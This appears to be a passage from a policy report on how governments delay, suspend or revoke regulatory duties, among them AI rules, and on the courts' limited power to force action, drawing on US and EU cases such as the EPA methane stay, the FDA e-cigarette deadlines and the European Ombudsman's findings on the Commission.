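The revocation of Biden's order is legally easy to reverse. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence, and revoking the order did not change that law. Another president could try to require similar reports, though some conservatives dispute that the Act covers them. But such demands are at the president's discretion under the Act, so nobody else can force the president to make them. No one could have challenged the revocation under the Administrative Procedure Act either, because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an agency.

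### Guidance on the government's own use of AI

Guidance is just as easy to replace. In March 2024 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test AI systems that affected people's rights or safety. Agencies generally had to stop using any system that did not meet minimum standards by 1 December. In April 2025 the office replaced this guidance on Trump's instructions. The new memorandum kept requirements for testing, impact assessments and human oversight but gave agencies another year to comply. Neither memorandum needed a vote in Congress, so the office issued the first within five months of Biden's order and the second within three months of Trump's.

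The budget office replaced its guidance, whereas BIS dropped the reporting rule altogether. One reason may be that the AI in Government Act of 2020 requires the office to issue guidance on this subject and update it every two years. A statute like this makes it harder for an administration to withdraw guidance without replacing it, though the administration can still decide most of the content.

Interim guidance works well while officials are still learning, because they can correct a mistake in weeks. But it is a poor substitute for a rule that has to outlast an election, because anyone who dislikes it can wait for the next administration to change it.

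### Suspending a finished rule

An agency has less freedom once a rule is final. In June 2016 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule requiring oil and gas companies to survey their sites for methane leaks by 3 June 2017 and repair any leaks within thirty days. Under a new administrator, Scott Pruitt, the EPA agreed to reconsider parts of the rule and suspended them for ninety days. It published the notice two days after the deadline, backdated the suspension to 2 June, and soon proposed to extend it to two years. Six environmental groups sued.

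In *Clean Air Council v. Pruitt* (2017), the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to strike down the EPA's suspension of a compliance deadline. The EPA argued that the court could not step in because the agency was still reconsidering the rule. The majority agreed that courts cannot review a decision to reconsider, but held that they can review a suspension that immediately frees companies from duties and penalties they would otherwise face. The dissenting judge thought that only making companies comply had obvious consequences for them. The majority compared this to saying that taking on a debt has legal consequences but forgiving one does not.

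The court also rejected the EPA's claim that it had an inherent power to pause its own rules. To change a final rule, an agency must publish a proposal and take comments, as it did when it made the rule. The Clean Air Act allows a pause of up to three months without that procedure only if critics raise an important objection that they had no practical chance to raise earlier. The court concluded that the oil and gas industry could have raised its objections earlier.

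The ruling came four weeks after the EPA published its notice. According to Bracewell's *DC Circuit Vacates EPA’s Initial Stay of Methane Rule Requirements*, the duties took effect again the same day, though the EPA could still pursue the two-year delay through the public procedure.

BIS treated a final AI rule much as the EPA treated its methane rule. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which was to restrict exports of advanced AI chips from 15 May. On 13 May, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* reports that, before BIS had published a formal notice, officials received instructions not to enforce the rule.

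Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent a new rule for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later. A former official quoted by Freifeld (2026) thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration. Ten months after BIS stopped enforcing the old rule, it had not issued the planned replacement.

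The methane ruling would be little help to anyone challenging a suspension of chip rules. Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review. The courts may therefore be unable to undo such a suspension, even if they would quickly undo a similar suspension of methane rules.

### Refusing to make a rule

An agency may have to explain why it has not made a rule. In 1999 a group of organisations petitioned the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The EPA refused in 2003, saying it had no power to regulate them and would prefer to wait even if it did. Its reasons for waiting were uncertainty in climate science, existing voluntary programmes and the risk of weakening the president's position in international talks. Governments have since given similar reasons for waiting to regulate AI.

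In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Clean Air Act covers greenhouse gases. Under the Act, the EPA "shall" set standards for pollutants from cars that, in its judgment, contribute to air pollution that endangers the public. The EPA could therefore decline to set standards only if it found that the gases did not contribute to climate change, or if it gave a reasonable explanation, grounded in the Act, for not deciding whether they did. Foreign policy and a preference for voluntary programmes were not acceptable reasons. Scientific uncertainty would have been acceptable only if it was too great for the EPA to form a judgment.

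The Court did not order the EPA to regulate. In December 2009 the agency found that greenhouse gases endanger the public, and in 2010 it issued its first greenhouse gas standards for cars, more than ten years after the petition. Under Trump, the EPA has since moved to withdraw the finding.

### Guidance that suspended a duty

Agencies can also use guidance to delay duties that a statute already imposes. American law requires companies to get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they sell a new tobacco product. In 2016 the FDA extended this requirement to e-cigarettes, many of which were already on sale, and gave their makers time to apply. Tobacco Control Laws' *American Academy of Pediatrics, et al. v. Food and Drug Administration* (2019) explains that the FDA later issued guidance, without taking public comments, that moved the application deadline to 2022 and let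 e-cigarettes stay on the market in the meantime. Paediatricians and health organisations sued.

The FDA argued that it alone could decide how to enforce the law. Courts usually leave such choices to agencies, and in 1985 the Supreme Court declined to review the FDA's refusal to act against drugs used in executions. But in May 2019 Paul Grimm, a federal judge in Maryland, ruled against the agency. According to FDA Law Blog's *Holidays and Red Herrings*, he held that a "wholesale suspension" of the approval requirement amounted to changing or revoking a rule, so the FDA had to consult the public first.

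When the guidance was struck down, the earlier deadlines had already passed, so in July 2019 Grimm gave makers ten months to apply (*American Academy of Pediatrics v. Food and Drug Administration*, U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland). Products with a pending application could stay on sale for up to a year. The health groups had asked for 120 days, but Grimm chose the FDA's suggestion, partly because a sudden shortage might have driven adults back to cigarettes.

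Courts normally send an unlawful decision back to the agency rather than set a deadline. Grimm justified setting one by citing the rapid rise in e-cigarette use among young people, which both sides called a public health crisis. He also found that the industry had purposely avoided applying and would probably continue to stall without a deadline.

The makers' defence resembles the argument for delaying the EU's high-risk AI rules. They said they could not complete their applications without more formal guidance, and that there were too few accredited laboratories for the testing. The FDA answered that it had already authorised more than a thousand tobacco products under the statute alone, and that companies could call it with questions. Grimm called the makers' claim about guidance disingenuous. European companies have a better case because the AI Act states its requirements in very general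 terms. Still, the dispute shows why a regulator should check such claims before accepting them.

Truth Initiative's *In Public Health Win, Federal Court Sets 10-Month Deadline for E-Cigarette Makers* (2019) gives the deadline as 12 May 2020. ACS CAN, one of the plaintiffs, reports in *Deeming Rule Litigation* that the case ended in the appeals court eight days before that date. The deadline was then moved to September because of the pandemic. Companies applied for millions of products, and the FDA missed the one-year limit for some of the best-selling brands. The health groups won, but by September 2020 the FDA had been in charge of e-cigarettes for more than four years, and most had been on sale without review throughout that time. Tobacco Control Laws reports that the court found the FDA's delay had contributed to the rise in e-cigarette use among young people.

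### The test for unreasonable delay

In each of these cases the agency had made a decision that a court could review. If an agency does nothing, people can ask a court to "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". Under a 2004 Supreme Court ruling, *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance*, they must identify a specific action that the law requires, such as publishing testing rules by a set date. A general duty to "promote safe AI" would be too vague.

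Courts then usually weigh six considerations from a 1984 decision, *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC*.

- The time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason".
- A timetable set by Congress may show what is reasonable.
- Delay is harder to excuse when it threatens health than when it costs money.
- Hurrying one task may hold up others that matter more.
- The court considers whose interests the delay harms, and how badly.
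- A delay can be unreasonable even if the agency acted in good faith.

These claims seldom succeed, because judges are reluctant to rearrange an agency's priorities. In 1991 a federal appeals court agreed that the FDA had taken much longer to review a company's generic drugs than the 180 days the law allowed. But the court refused to order the FDA to hurry, because that would only have moved the company ahead of others in the queue.

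Even a successful claim can take years. In 1993 campaigners asked the federal workplace safety agency to tighten its limit on hexavalent chromium, which causes lung cancer. An appeals court refused to intervene in 1998 and ordered a timetable only after a second case in 2002. The agency issued the new limit in 2006.

### Why these cases rarely help with frontier AI

The Clean Air Act required the EPA to act, and the tobacco law required approval before sale. No American statute gives an agency a comparable duty over the safety of frontier models, so an agency that doesn't regulate them usually breaks no law. Courts also don't order legislatures to legislate, so nobody can sue Congress for failing to pass an AI bill. A British court would not make ministers introduce the bill they promised.

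Outsiders could ask a court to enforce a deadline set in a statute. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and the Commerce Department missed the bill's 180-day limit for writing licensing rules, someone harmed by the delay could ask a court to set a new date. The generic drug case shows that the court might refuse.

Anyone who sued would also need standing, which means showing that the delay harmed them in particular. Massachusetts could show that it was losing coastline. A catastrophic risk from a frontier model, by contrast, may threaten everyone equally until something goes wrong. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that a group of doctors had no standing to challenge the FDA's looser rules on an abortion drug. That ruling may make it harder for groups like the paediatricians to sue over delays that harm the public.

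### The European Ombudsman's findings

People who object to how the European Commission prepared a proposal can complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In November 2025 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared three sets of proposals it called urgent, on companies' sustainability duties, farm policy and migrant smuggling. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025) does not cover the proposal to delay the high-risk AI rules, which the Commission had published six days earlier.

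The Commission's rules normally require an impact assessment and a public consultation before it makes a proposal with significant effects. The rules allow exceptions for urgency but do not define it, so Anjinho concluded that the Commission's leaders could call almost anything urgent. For the sustainability proposal, the Commission recorded its decision to skip an impact assessment in an email that gave no reason. Its departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft. For the farm proposal, the Commission published its supporting evidence seven months after the change became law.

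The sustainability case is the closest to the AI delay. The Commission said it had to act urgently because it wanted to postpone duties that would soon apply. But any postponement is urgent if the Commission proposes it shortly before the deadline, so this reason could excuse the Commission from an impact assessment almost every time.

The Commission replied that its rules were not legally binding. Anjinho answered that an institution limits its own discretion when it publishes such rules, so it needs good reasons to depart from them. She closed the cases on 23 June 2026 in the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026). The Commission had agreed to record exceptions and explain them publicly, but its proposed criteria for urgency included "political context", which she found too vague. The Commission also promised to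 publish its evidence within three months of an urgent proposal, but legislators had passed the farm law in two months.

These findings are not binding, as The Good Lobby's *EU Commission faces renewed scrutiny for bypassing its own rules* (2026) acknowledges. Anjinho can embarrass the Commission and monitor what it does next, but she cannot annul a law or stop a vote.

A stricter definition of urgency might not have affected the AI delay, because the Commission justified the missing impact assessment by saying it had no options worth comparing. In April 2026 it also introduced a category of "targeted initiatives", which make an existing law work better without significantly changing its aims. It had described the AI amendment in similar terms. Initiatives in this category may face lighter requirements, and the European Ombudsman has not yet taken a position on the category.

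When the Commission provides no study, Parliament can commission its own, as it did for the migrant-smuggling proposals. But by the final negotiations on the AI amendment, it was too late for a proper study, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*.

Anjinho has opened a separate inquiry into AI guidance after a member of the European Parliament complained. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep information on the energy they use in development. The complaint alleges that the Code of Practice exempts them from this duty in some circumstances, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026). As in the e-cigarette case, the dispute is about whether guidance can relax a legal duty.

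### Who could ask the Court of Justice to annul a postponement

Only the EU's courts can annul an EU law. Member states, Parliament, the Council and the Commission can all ask the Court of Justice to do so without showing that the law affects them. But all three institutions had backed the AI postponement, so the only likely challenger was a member state that disagreed. The time limit for a challenge is about two months from publication, so it ran out in October 2026.

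Private individuals and organisations can challenge legislation directly only if it concerns them "individually". Since the *Plaumann* case of 1963, the Court has read this to mean that the law must affect them because of something that sets them apart from everyone else. This makes a delay that harms many people in the same way hard for any of them to challenge. A job applicant who has to wait sixteen more months for protection, for example, is in the same position as every other applicant and so cannot challenge the delay directly.

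An applicant could still sue an employer in a national court and argue that the postponement was invalid. The judge could then refer that question to the Court of Justice. The lack of an impact assessment would probably not be enough to win the case. In 2019 the Court upheld a firearms law that the Czech Republic had challenged partly for lacking one, finding that legislators had enough other information.

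EU courts can also rule against an institution that misses a legal deadline. The Commission had until December 2013 to set criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. It missed the deadline, saying that it first had to complete an impact assessment, and Sweden sued. In 2015 the EU's General Court held that the duty was clear and did not depend on the assessment. In September 2017 the Commission adopted the criteria for biocides, which include disinfectants and pest control products.

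A similar case could arise if the Commission, which must add AI requirements to the EU's machinery law, fails to do so in time for August 2028. A member state or Parliament could take it to court, but the Swedish case suggests that the requirements might still come years late.
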